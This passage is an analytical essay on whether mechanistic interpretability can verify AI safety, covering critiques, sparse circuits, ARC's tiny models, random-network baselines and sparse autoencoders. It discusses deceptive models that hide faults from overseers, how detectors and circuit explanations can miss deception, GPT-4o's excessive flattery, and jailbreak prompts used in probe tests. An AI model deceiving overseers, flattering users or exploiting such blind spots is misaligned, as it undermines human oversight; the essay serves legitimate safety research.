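Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers have the wrong picture of what they are studying. They think a large AI model is more like the weather or a brain than a clock that can be patiently taken apart, as the word "mechanistic" suggests. In their view, it has a vast number of parts that affect one another weakly, and its behaviour appears only when they work together. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

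They also argue that the numbers that make up a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough to keep in mind would take less than a kilobyte, making it at least a billion times shorter than the model. If so short an explanation existed, they say, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. An explanation that leaves out most of the model will also tend to miss rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

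But an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's head. No lawyer remembers the whole of a country's tax law, but a good one can find the part that applies to her client. People can also understand a rule that wasn't obvious in advance. Nobody would have chosen to do clock arithmetic with waves, yet people could follow the method once they found it in a network. Clock arithmetic is admittedly a much tidier task than recognising a pedestrian. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a guide to a model's usual behaviour may leave out a fault that appears once in a million requests.

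Potts responds to arguments from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He overstates how much people designed, since training produces the network itself. But researchers do have an advantage over biologists, because they can record everything that happens in a network, run it again and switch off any part. The comparison with biology also suggests that success may be modest, since drug companies still have to test new drugs on patients even though biologists know a great deal about the human body.

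Dmitry Vaintrob replies in more detail in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He accepts that people probably won't understand an AI system down to the last neuron, but thinks they don't need to. An engineer can work out from a bridge's beams and loads whether it will stand, without knowing how each crystal in the steel vibrates, because such small details affect the large structure only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. Physicists call this separation of scales. If neural networks have it too, deception would be a large-scale behaviour. Only a handful of such behaviours might be active each time a model produces a word, so checking them all could take little work.

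Vaintrob also answers an objection from cryptography, that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no one could ever find it. He agrees, but points out that developers get their networks from training, and that trained networks are a special class that need not hide deception this way. Similarly, engineers prove that particular programs are correct, even though no method can prove facts about every possible program.

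He acknowledges that his replies show only that interpretability might work, and he thinks none of his stories is more than 50 per cent likely. He also says they don't show that interpretability matters more than governance, behavioural testing or the theory of agents. So he gives a reason to keep some people on interpretability, and critics who only want fewer people working on it can accept everything he says.

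Hendrycks and Hiscott's weather example relies on the same separation of scales. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because pressure and temperature capture what the molecules do together. Their dispute with Vaintrob is therefore partly about where to begin. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals. Representation engineering also requires researchers to look inside the model, so if he is right, much of the neglected work is another way of studying internals and is close to the work he criticizes.

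The two approaches may also overlap. A commenter on Hendrycks and Hiscott's article described an experiment on a small language model trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features found with a sparse autoencoder, 13 had almost no effect when the researchers removed them one at a time. When they grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report of one experiment, but it suggests that researchers can start with small parts and find the kind of pattern Hendrycks wants.

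Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the record. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, but they hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different set of texts and found another pattern.
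- A team at DeepMind spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail. These failures are good evidence against the particular methods, but how much they count against the whole field depends on how likely those methods were to succeed. Potts's admission may be more damaging, since he defends the field. He thinks that gains in AI safety have come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and careful software design, and in August 2025 he had no success story for interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far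 as the public knows, they did not need to analyse the model's circuits.

### All or nothing

A critic may accept that researchers will explain a good deal and still argue that it won't be enough. In a comment on Segerie's post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". He meant research that builds up from small parts, such as neurons and circuits. He thought methods that start from a model's overall behaviour or large-scale patterns could be useful without ambitious success.

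Greenblatt says ambitious success would require researchers to be able to divide a model into parts, pick one at random and almost always give an explanation that accounts for 90 per cent of the optimisation that went into it. If people could explain a whole model this well, they could use the explanation to build one that performed as if it had received 90 per cent of the original training.

This standard is much stricter than it sounds, because training improves a model quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose a model's error falls from 10 to 4 during training, and reaches 7 after only 1 per cent of the training computation. An explanation that brings the error down to 7 accounts for half of the improvement but only 1 per cent of the computation. Greenblatt thought one well-known explanation, of neurons that detect curves in images, accounted for about half of the improvement and probably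 well under 10 per cent of the computation. Researchers had also chosen parts that were easy to explain.

A full explanation of a model would be enormous. Greenblatt guesses that human concepts would make it at most a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would mean at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three years of full-time work to read it once. People would need a way to query the explanation, which Greenblatt includes in his definition of success.

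Greenblatt's claim depends partly on Segerie's. He argues that a partial explanation can't compete with simpler methods for telling whether a model is deceptive, not that it is worthless in itself. If a model could fool those methods, a partial explanation would be more valuable, even if it were no more complete. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) later opened with a milder version of his view: the work is far from useful, but it is hard to be sure that a new field will fail, and methods can become useful by gradually growing more powerful.

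Partly successful interpretability could help most with finding faults. Suppose a deceptive model has 20 internal traces of deception, and a weak tool has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one. If the detections are independent, the tool will find at least one trace about 88 per cent of the time, which is enough to make developers investigate. The same tool would be almost useless for ruling deception out. It would also be much less likely to detect deception if the traces were all of one kind, since it might miss them all for the same reason.

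The forum post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* defends this kind of modest aim. It proposes that researchers give up on near-certainty and try to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model, making deception harder and riskier for it. The post also argues that a method can be valuable even if it fails on superintelligent systems, because earlier systems may already be dangerous and would be extremely useful if people could control them. But it says that interpretability would probably not be the first choice for these earlier systems, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning offers easier gains.

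### How hard alignment is

Whether partial success is worth much therefore depends on which systems a person fears. Suppose that an optimist thinks 80 per cent of the risk comes from early systems, which are dangerous but still within people's power to supervise. A pessimist like Soares puts only 10 per cent there and the rest on later systems that far outthink us. They are comparing three interpretability projects, and they agree on what each would achieve:

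| Project | Early risk removed | Later risk removed | Total risk removed, optimist's view | Total risk removed, pessimist's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe that catches many deceptive models today but won't work on far more capable ones | 10% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| A study of whether a model's concept of honesty survives as the model grows more capable | 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| An explanation of one more arithmetic circuit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

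The numbers are invented, but they show where the optimist and the pessimist disagree. Both would choose the study of honesty over the arithmetic circuit. The optimist would choose it to learn when today's safety methods will stop working, and the pessimist to learn whether anyone can track a concept in a system that is changing quickly. A critic could therefore persuade both of them to stop funding arithmetic circuits without first settling how hard alignment is.

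The optimist ranks the probe first by a wide margin, while the pessimist would rather fund the study of honesty. With these figures, the probe is the better choice for anyone who thinks more than a quarter of the risk comes from early systems. More tests of the probe on today's models would not resolve the disagreement, because the two already agree on how well it works there.

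## Whether normal science is what verification needs

People who disagree about how dangerous future AI systems will be can still agree that someone should check those systems before anyone relies on them. According to the main reply to the streetlight critique, which starts from that need, interpretability attracts researchers because it resembles normal science, and a safety check needs much the same things normal science does.

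### The reply, premise by premise

The first premise is that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it.

The second premise is that a better check must be one that outsiders can repeat, because a company that has spent billions on a model is a poor judge of its safety. The checkers also need shared measures, or two teams that reach different verdicts can't tell whose method is better. People must also be able to find the check's errors, since wrongly declaring a model safe may do more harm than not checking it at all.

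Interpretability researchers can claim to meet all three requirements. They often publish their models and code, they score explanations in ways that let teams compete, and they regularly refute one another. These practices may attract students because they make work quick to finish and easy to publish, but they would also help an inspector trust the results.

Amodei hopes that inspecting a model will eventually work like a brain scan and be very likely to find a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to flaws that let users get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems falls well short of showing that a model has none. If a scan finds each fault nine times in ten and a model has five faults, the chance of finding all five is only 59 per cent. Amodei also admits a gap between the theory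 and its practical value. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for measurable progress in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs, which rules out only a few possibilities each time. A debugger lets the programmer look at everything, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that the same is true of human-level AI, and that measurable goals have helped researchers make very fast progress towards it.

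Freedman's cardiologists also had a clear question and a reliable instrument, but they measured the wrong thing. The reply therefore depends on whether interpretability researchers are measuring the right thing.

### Testing the explanation of a feature

One of the two tests that Gao's essay recommends checks whether people understand what a feature responds to. It has four steps:

1. Write an explanation of when the feature is active, such as "on text that follows a single quotation mark".
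2. Use only that explanation to predict how active the feature will be at each point in some new text.
3. Run the model on the new text, with the predicted activity in place of the real activity.
4. Compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

The explanation passes if the model does as well as before. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct continuation. Suppose a model normally gives the right closing quotation mark a probability of 95 per cent, for a loss of 0.05. With the feature switched off, it can only guess, so the probability falls to 50 per cent and the loss rises to 0.69. If the predicted activity brings the probability back to 80 per cent, the loss is 0.22, and the explanation has recovered about 73 per cent of what the feature contributes but leaves out something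 else the feature does.

The explanation may leave out how strongly the feature is active, which can carry information beyond whether it is on or off. In one small model that OpenAI studied, a single feature has one level outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. The explanation "active inside lists" would fail the test on any task that depends on whether a list is nested.

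### Testing a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means disabling parts of the network and measuring what changes. To find out whether the circuit is sufficient for a task, they disable everything outside it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this by freezing each outside part at its average activity over the training text, so that it no longer responds to the input. If the loss on the task stays low, the circuit is sufficient. They then disable only the circuit, and if performance collapses, the circuit is also necessary.

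The choice of text for the averages matters. If researchers averaged only over examples of the task, the frozen parts would still carry whatever those examples have in common, such as the fact that a quotation is open, and the circuit would receive that information without having to compute it.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter. As Gao and colleagues describe it, an explanation has to meet two conditions:

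- If it treats two values of a part as having the same meaning, researchers can swap one for the other.
- If it treats a part as irrelevant, researchers can give that part any value that it takes on other training text.

In both cases the researchers compare performance before and after the change, and the explanation passes if performance does not fall.

Scrubbing is a harder test to pass than freezing. Suppose a part thought to be irrelevant has a value of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, averaging 1, and a later part activates only for values above 1.5. If researchers freeze the first part at 1, the later part never activates and the circuit passes. If they give the first part its ordinary values, the later part activates half the time and the circuit may fail.

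Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The circuits meet the first condition only on some tasks, and in early trials the second condition was much harder to meet than the test that uses averages. The researchers think the averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an unnatural value usually harms performance. That may be true on the whole, but the example shows how the opposite can happen.

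They also rejected activation patching, a test in which researchers copy activity between two similar inputs to see which parts change the answer. In one of their tasks, a model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so copying between them doesn't show which part of the circuit carries the name. Good scores were much easier to get with this test, but the circuits left out parts the model needed.

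### OpenAI's sparse circuits

The standard example of a circuit in a language model dates from 2022. Researchers explained how GPT-2 small, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. According to Gao's essay, the circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so this one simple behaviour involves over 1,500 channels. The researchers did not try to explain the layers of neurons between the heads.

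Gao and colleagues tried to make the model itself easier to analyze. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights (connection strengths) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that achieved an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted its training text equally well.

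The circuit for closing a string has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

The researchers also found a fault by studying another circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. For illustration, one open bracket in 10 tokens (pieces of text) gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did when the researchers tested it on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched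 brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also fooled ordinary, non-sparse models of similar ability.

This is much better evidence for the reply than the size of the circuits, because the researchers understood a mechanism, predicted a failure from it and confirmed the failure in the whole model. But the result is small. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and the failure was only a misplaced bracket.

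Gao writes that the new method explains behaviours roughly as complex as those explained in 2022, using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the 2022 team explained an existing model, while OpenAI's team built new models to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that his team can extend the method to existing models.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that these models will ever match the leading ones. One way around this is a bridge, a set of learned translations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. In a preliminary test, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in an ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to produce the other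 type of mark. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important subject, such as deception. That would connect the work to a safety problem, but they have not yet done it.

### Whether findings accumulate and errors come to light

Other researchers quickly built on the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights as well as whole circuits. It reports that they can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, and that the same does not hold for ordinary models.

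The forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the main results but gives evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute. Its author did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A safety inspector would want outsiders like this, who can rerun a company's experiment and have no reason to protect its conclusions.

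Researchers have found errors in other popular methods too. They turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too jumbled to interpret. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons do just as well when the aim is to describe a model's activity with few active parts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool for tracing circuits in large models. In a toy model whose workings were known in advance, the tool could replace a chain of steps with shortcuts that gave the same answers.

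That matters for the kind of result Amodei cites as progress. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An unfaithful tool might report a direct link from Dallas to Austin. It would still predict the answer correctly, but an inspector would never learn about the middle step, which could be the important one in a model that deceives people.

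These corrections support the reply's claim that researchers in this field find one another's mistakes. They are less reassuring about any particular result, because researchers had often used a method for some time before anyone found its faults. An inspector deciding whether to approve a model can't wait to see whether later work refutes the method used.

### The strongest measures score zero

Gao admits in his essay that every existing interpretability method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures he and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as a sign of health because the field still has something to aim for. He expects the field to progress by passing stronger and stronger tests.

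However, researchers can't use a measure on which everyone scores zero to decide which of two methods is better, so in practice they rely on the weaker tests. Gao also says that nobody wants to write a paper that explains the same sort of behaviour as before with more rigour, because it would look no more impressive than the last one. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

Researchers are attracted by measures on which they can show success, but nobody has yet succeeded on the measures that the most demanding kind of verification needs. This weakens the reply that the features that attract researchers are the ones verification needs. Someone who chooses interpretability for its quick results has a reason to stay with the weaker tests.

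### A model with 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models that shows how far full understanding has to go. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and do simple jobs such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers also worked hard on a model with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

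ARC sets a clear standard for an explanation. It must let researchers estimate a model's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. They can then check whether this estimate is as precise as one from testing the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

For full understanding, ARC adds a second test that measures the total surprise in an explanation in bits. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit. The explanation is complete when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the model, also measured in bits. A larger total means the researchers have listed facts about the model without finding the reason for them.

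The test works well on a model with 10 parameters that compares two numbers. ARC checked the signs of all 10 parameters and the sizes of four, for 14 bits, and made four more comparisons, for 4 bits. It also found two pairs of quantities equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which counts as 11 bits for each pair. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection in training. From the small remaining inequality, ARC calculated that the model should fail about once in 2π × 2¹¹ cases, or once in 13,000. That was very close to the measured rate, and finding it by testing would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

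The model with 432 parameters takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers found that one of its 16 neurons tracks the largest number seen so far, up to the one before last, and that others track the largest number with one of the recent ones left out. They understood the idea well enough to design a 22-neuron version by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many connections to untangle in the same way, small errors in the explanation build up, and the researchers still can't calculate how often the trained model fails.

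ARC's researchers know enough to build a better machine for the job, but not enough to say how reliable the existing one is. People often call both kinds of knowledge understanding, but verification requires the second. The neurons they did explain were the ones with few strong connections, so sparse training may help. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It calls understanding the small models practically a prerequisite for understanding large language models, since those can easily do the same tasks.

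### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Amodei wants an MRI scan for AI, and neuroscientists have shown how MRI scans can mislead. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The team had tested so many places that some were bound to look active by chance. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, for example, testing 10,000 places would produce about ten false alarms.

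*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers have found plausible explanations of such networks using probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other common methods.

In one of the paper's new experiments, probes read the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, and told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than chance. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. A random network scrambles a review without destroying all the information in it, so a probe can still pick up traces of the words.

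Genuine findings can survive the comparison. The middle layers of BERT did better than random networks at identifying parts of speech, and the final layers of another model, Pythia-160m, did better at locating places on a map. The paper proposes the comparison as a general test. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

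(1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

With 20 random networks, the p-value is 4.8 per cent if none of them does as well and 9.5 per cent if one does. A finding therefore passes at the usual 5 per cent level only if it beats all 20.

Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. A network may have two separate routes to the same answer, in which case a circuit containing either route alone is sufficient. If the answer is a lie, a developer who finds and removes one route may wrongly think the fault is gone. Checking whether a circuit is necessary helps, because performance will not collapse when researchers disable only one route. OpenAI's sparse circuits passed that check, but the check does not rule out every other way for a wrong explanation to fit the evidence.

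The salmon paper partly helps defenders of interpretability, since it exposes an error and offers a test that anyone can run. But Méloux and colleagues also make a comparison that is awkward for them: ordinary benchmarks, which score a model's answers, already address a well-posed question with a single right answer. If verification mainly needed clear problems and shared measures, behavioural testing would often be the better choice. The case for interpretability has to rest on Amodei's first point, that a deceptive model's behaviour may hide what its internals reveal. Interpretability's resemblance to normal science is useful only if that is true.

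### Problems that are not puzzles

Kuhn himself warned that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that it cannot state as puzzles. He gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution.

OpenAI's 20 tasks are puzzles in Kuhn's sense. Each has a right answer, and researchers knew beforehand that the model could find it. Nobody has that assurance when asking whether a model would betray its overseers if it had the chance. When Gao (2025) announced the sparse circuits on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, noting that the goals and principles a model uses for important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

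Verifying a claim about a circuit also doesn't establish that the model is safe. Suppose researchers prove that one circuit recognises questions about how people supervise the model. Safety still depends on what the rest of the model does with that signal, which might be to answer carefully or to hide something. To show that the model is safe, researchers would need to trace every important use of the signal and show that the circuit works the same way on untested inputs. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether each small region of data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation that covers them all. If so, researchers could keep solving puzzles without ever being able to make a general claim about the model.

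Insulation is a risk, but it isn't inevitable. Researchers can choose circuits that matter more, as OpenAI's proposal to study deception would require, and a paradigm that can't express a problem today may be able to later. But Kuhn's remark means that fast progress on puzzles isn't evidence that either of these is happening.

### Whether anyone could fully understand a model

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought its goal was unattainable because AI systems contain more detail than any person can hold. A person could look up only the detail that bears on a given question, as a lawyer does with tax law. But the commenter argued that to be certain of the answer, she would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.

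Someone could lower the goal further and ask only for answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter was once more hopeful about this goal but became discouraged by what researchers find inside models. In self-repair, for example, other parts of a network take over when researchers disable one. If a part contributes 3 points to the right answer and a backup adds 2 when that part is disabled, the experiment will show an effect of only 1 point. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal "ambitious".

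The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the commenter wanted most of this research to continue. It may lead to new tools and is more likely to apply to very different future systems. The commenter objected to justifying the work by a goal that is probably impossible. A critic can make the same point about the reply from verification. If the goal is a guarantee that nobody can obtain, it can't justify the field's present size, and defenders should name the more modest goal they expect to reach.

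Another commenter argued that many safety methods find a warning signal and then train or select models to reduce it, which may teach the models to hide the fault. With a deeper understanding, developers could find the cause of the fault and correct it there. This commenter would call a project promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI systems, even if its results now look very limited. That is a fair standard for basic science, but the safety of models released during those ten years would depend on other methods.

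### How the reply does at each grade

The reply is strongest when verification means finding a known kind of fault. Researchers can agree on examples of the fault, publish a detector and compare it with random networks and simpler methods. Clear problems, shared measures and a way to expose errors help at every step. But this task needs little of what Gao is defending, since a probe can find a known fault without anyone understanding the circuit behind it. The argument therefore supports pragmatic interpretability more than the ambitious kind.

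The bracket-counting circuit is a real but tiny success at finding unsuspected faults, because the researchers learned of the weakness by working out the mechanism. But they chose the task in advance, and a checker who doesn't know what is wrong has no task to start from. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that people could find the string-closing circuit without a task, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. The usual measures don't test whether a method would reveal a fault nobody had thought of, so a team can produce small, faithful circuits for years without finding out.

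Interpretability could offer something that behavioural tests cannot by ruling out a fault, but the reply fails here for now. Ruling out a fault requires a complete explanation, and no current method passes the strongest tests of completeness. Even an accurate estimate of the kind ARC wants would give a model's average failure rate on random inputs, which would not rule out failure on inputs chosen by someone who wanted the model to fail.

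ARC has at least turned part of this problem into a puzzle. It challenges researchers to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter model from the model's structure, as precisely as they could by random testing with the same amount of computation. The problem is exact, anyone can download the model, and wrong answers are easy to detect, so it has every feature the reply praises. But quick success is unlikely, and a student could work on it for a year and have nothing to show an employer. Critics say the same risk keeps people away from the hard problems outside interpretability.

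## Easy tasks and easy measures within interpretability

A student who doesn't want to risk a year on ARC's 432-parameter model can choose easier work within interpretability, such as studying a simple-looking behaviour in a small model and reporting a score that was always likely to improve. Critics who accept that interpretability is worth doing can still object if too many researchers do this. Interpretability researchers have supplied much of the evidence for this narrower objection.

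### Toy tasks and a separate curve

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the objection in 2023 in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He also discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023), along with a benchmark he helped develop to test whether interpretability tools can find faults deliberately hidden in a network. Casper wanted researchers to judge their tools by whether they help engineers find and fix problems. He thought most interpretability work was not designed to meet that standard.

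Casper argued that some of the best-known papers relied on hand-picked examples. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular neurons, to show what each neuron responds to. The images at the top of their article are easy to describe, but Casper found that typical images from a public collection were much less clear. Olah's team also checked its reading of one neuron against real photographs that activated it, and Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs. In a 2020 experiment, people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from generated images. A commenter replied that generated images can show which part of a photograph activates the neuron. Casper accepted this but still thought a test on a practical task would have made a stronger case.

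Casper had a similar complaint about the behaviours that researchers chose to explain, such as clock arithmetic and the completion of sentences about Mary and John. The explanation of the Mary and John circuit amounts to a rule that lists the names so far, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the rule gives Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answers Charlie. The researchers had explained how the model handles the sentences they selected, but not how it finds indirect objects in general.

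The papers did not explain why they used these tasks. If a team looks at 50 behaviours and publishes the one with the tidiest circuit, readers will learn little about the other 49. Casper also pointed out that a short program could do each of these tasks, which made it easy to guess what the network might be doing. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve with a short program, and he expected dangerous faults to have complicated causes too.

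Casper also complained that people judge interpretability by a separate standard. In *EIS II*, an early post in the series, he recalled that in 2015 Google's image software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. He imagined a brilliant interpretability researcher who worked hard to analyse the model and published a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. He concluded that a method deserves no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. In a later post he listed achievements that researchers using other methods had already made, such as finding hidden faults and removing neurons responsible for bias, and asked readers how impressed they would be if circuit researchers made them.

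Commenters defended toy problems as a way to test immature methods with little effort, and one pointed out that they have often led to theories that worked on real problems. Casper did not want to abolish toy problems, and he said that the work on clock arithmetic left little doubt about how the network worked. He objected to toy problems taking up most of the field's effort. His criticism still applies to some recent work, such as OpenAI's close study of three hand-picked circuits.

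### How a sparse autoencoder keeps score

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to address part of Casper's criticism. Researchers could run them on large models and find millions of features automatically, without first picking a behaviour to explain.

Let *x* be the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at one point in a text. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list of feature activities, *f*. The second half, the decoder, uses *f* to produce a reconstruction of the original list, *x̂*. Training adjusts both halves to make this total as small as possible, averaged over a great deal of text:

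‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activity and the copy. The second is a penalty for using features. *S*(*f*) is the sum of the feature activities in the original design, and the number of active features in a later one from Google DeepMind. Without a penalty, the SAE could copy the activity well by using a little of every feature, and the features would probably be meaningless to people.

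The number λ sets how heavily training penalises active features. Suppose that *S*(*f*) counts active features and that one more would reduce the error by 3. Training will favour using it if λ is 2, but not if λ is 4. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

Researchers can plot this trade-off with the number of active features on one axis and the error on the other. If two designs both use 50 features at a time, and one leaves 20 per cent of the activity unexplained while the other leaves 15, the second is better by this measure. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers confirmed in Transformer Circuits that two newer designs had a clear advantage over the original. They also wanted to check that the features had not become harder to interpret, which the plot does not measure.

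Progress of this kind is easy to report. Anyone with enough computing power can measure both quantities without knowing the model's real features, and each new design can yield a new paper. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most studies for scoring SAEs in this way, or by how well a model still predicts text when it uses the SAE's copy. It adds that few studies rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods on a useful task.

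A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input well from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In the conference version, three of four leading designs explained around 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

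Before Anthropic published its next SAE paper in May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about it. He was 99 per cent sure that people would look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge by eye whether they seemed coherent. In *EIS XIII* (2024), written when the paper came out, he praised its experiments but said that it fell short of his expectations. He had begun to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety did. The creator of a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, judged that only the first three predictions had come true. Traders bet on whether anyone would bring the total to eight within a year, and the market resolved to no. This is a rough measure, since Casper wrote the list and one person judged it, but the prediction he was surest of, that people would judge features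 by eye, was also among the easiest to fulfil.

### Giving SAEs a job

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported how well SAEs detected prompts in which a user wants help causing harm, a task that people outside interpretability care about.

They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because it can use thousands of numbers, it might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features has fewer ways to do this. If each feature stood for a real concept, such a probe should find the concepts that matter and keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

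The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the test used two jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. The team also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it or repeat it in capitals. A probe that responded only to violent words would therefore do badly. All the probes used the activity of one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters.

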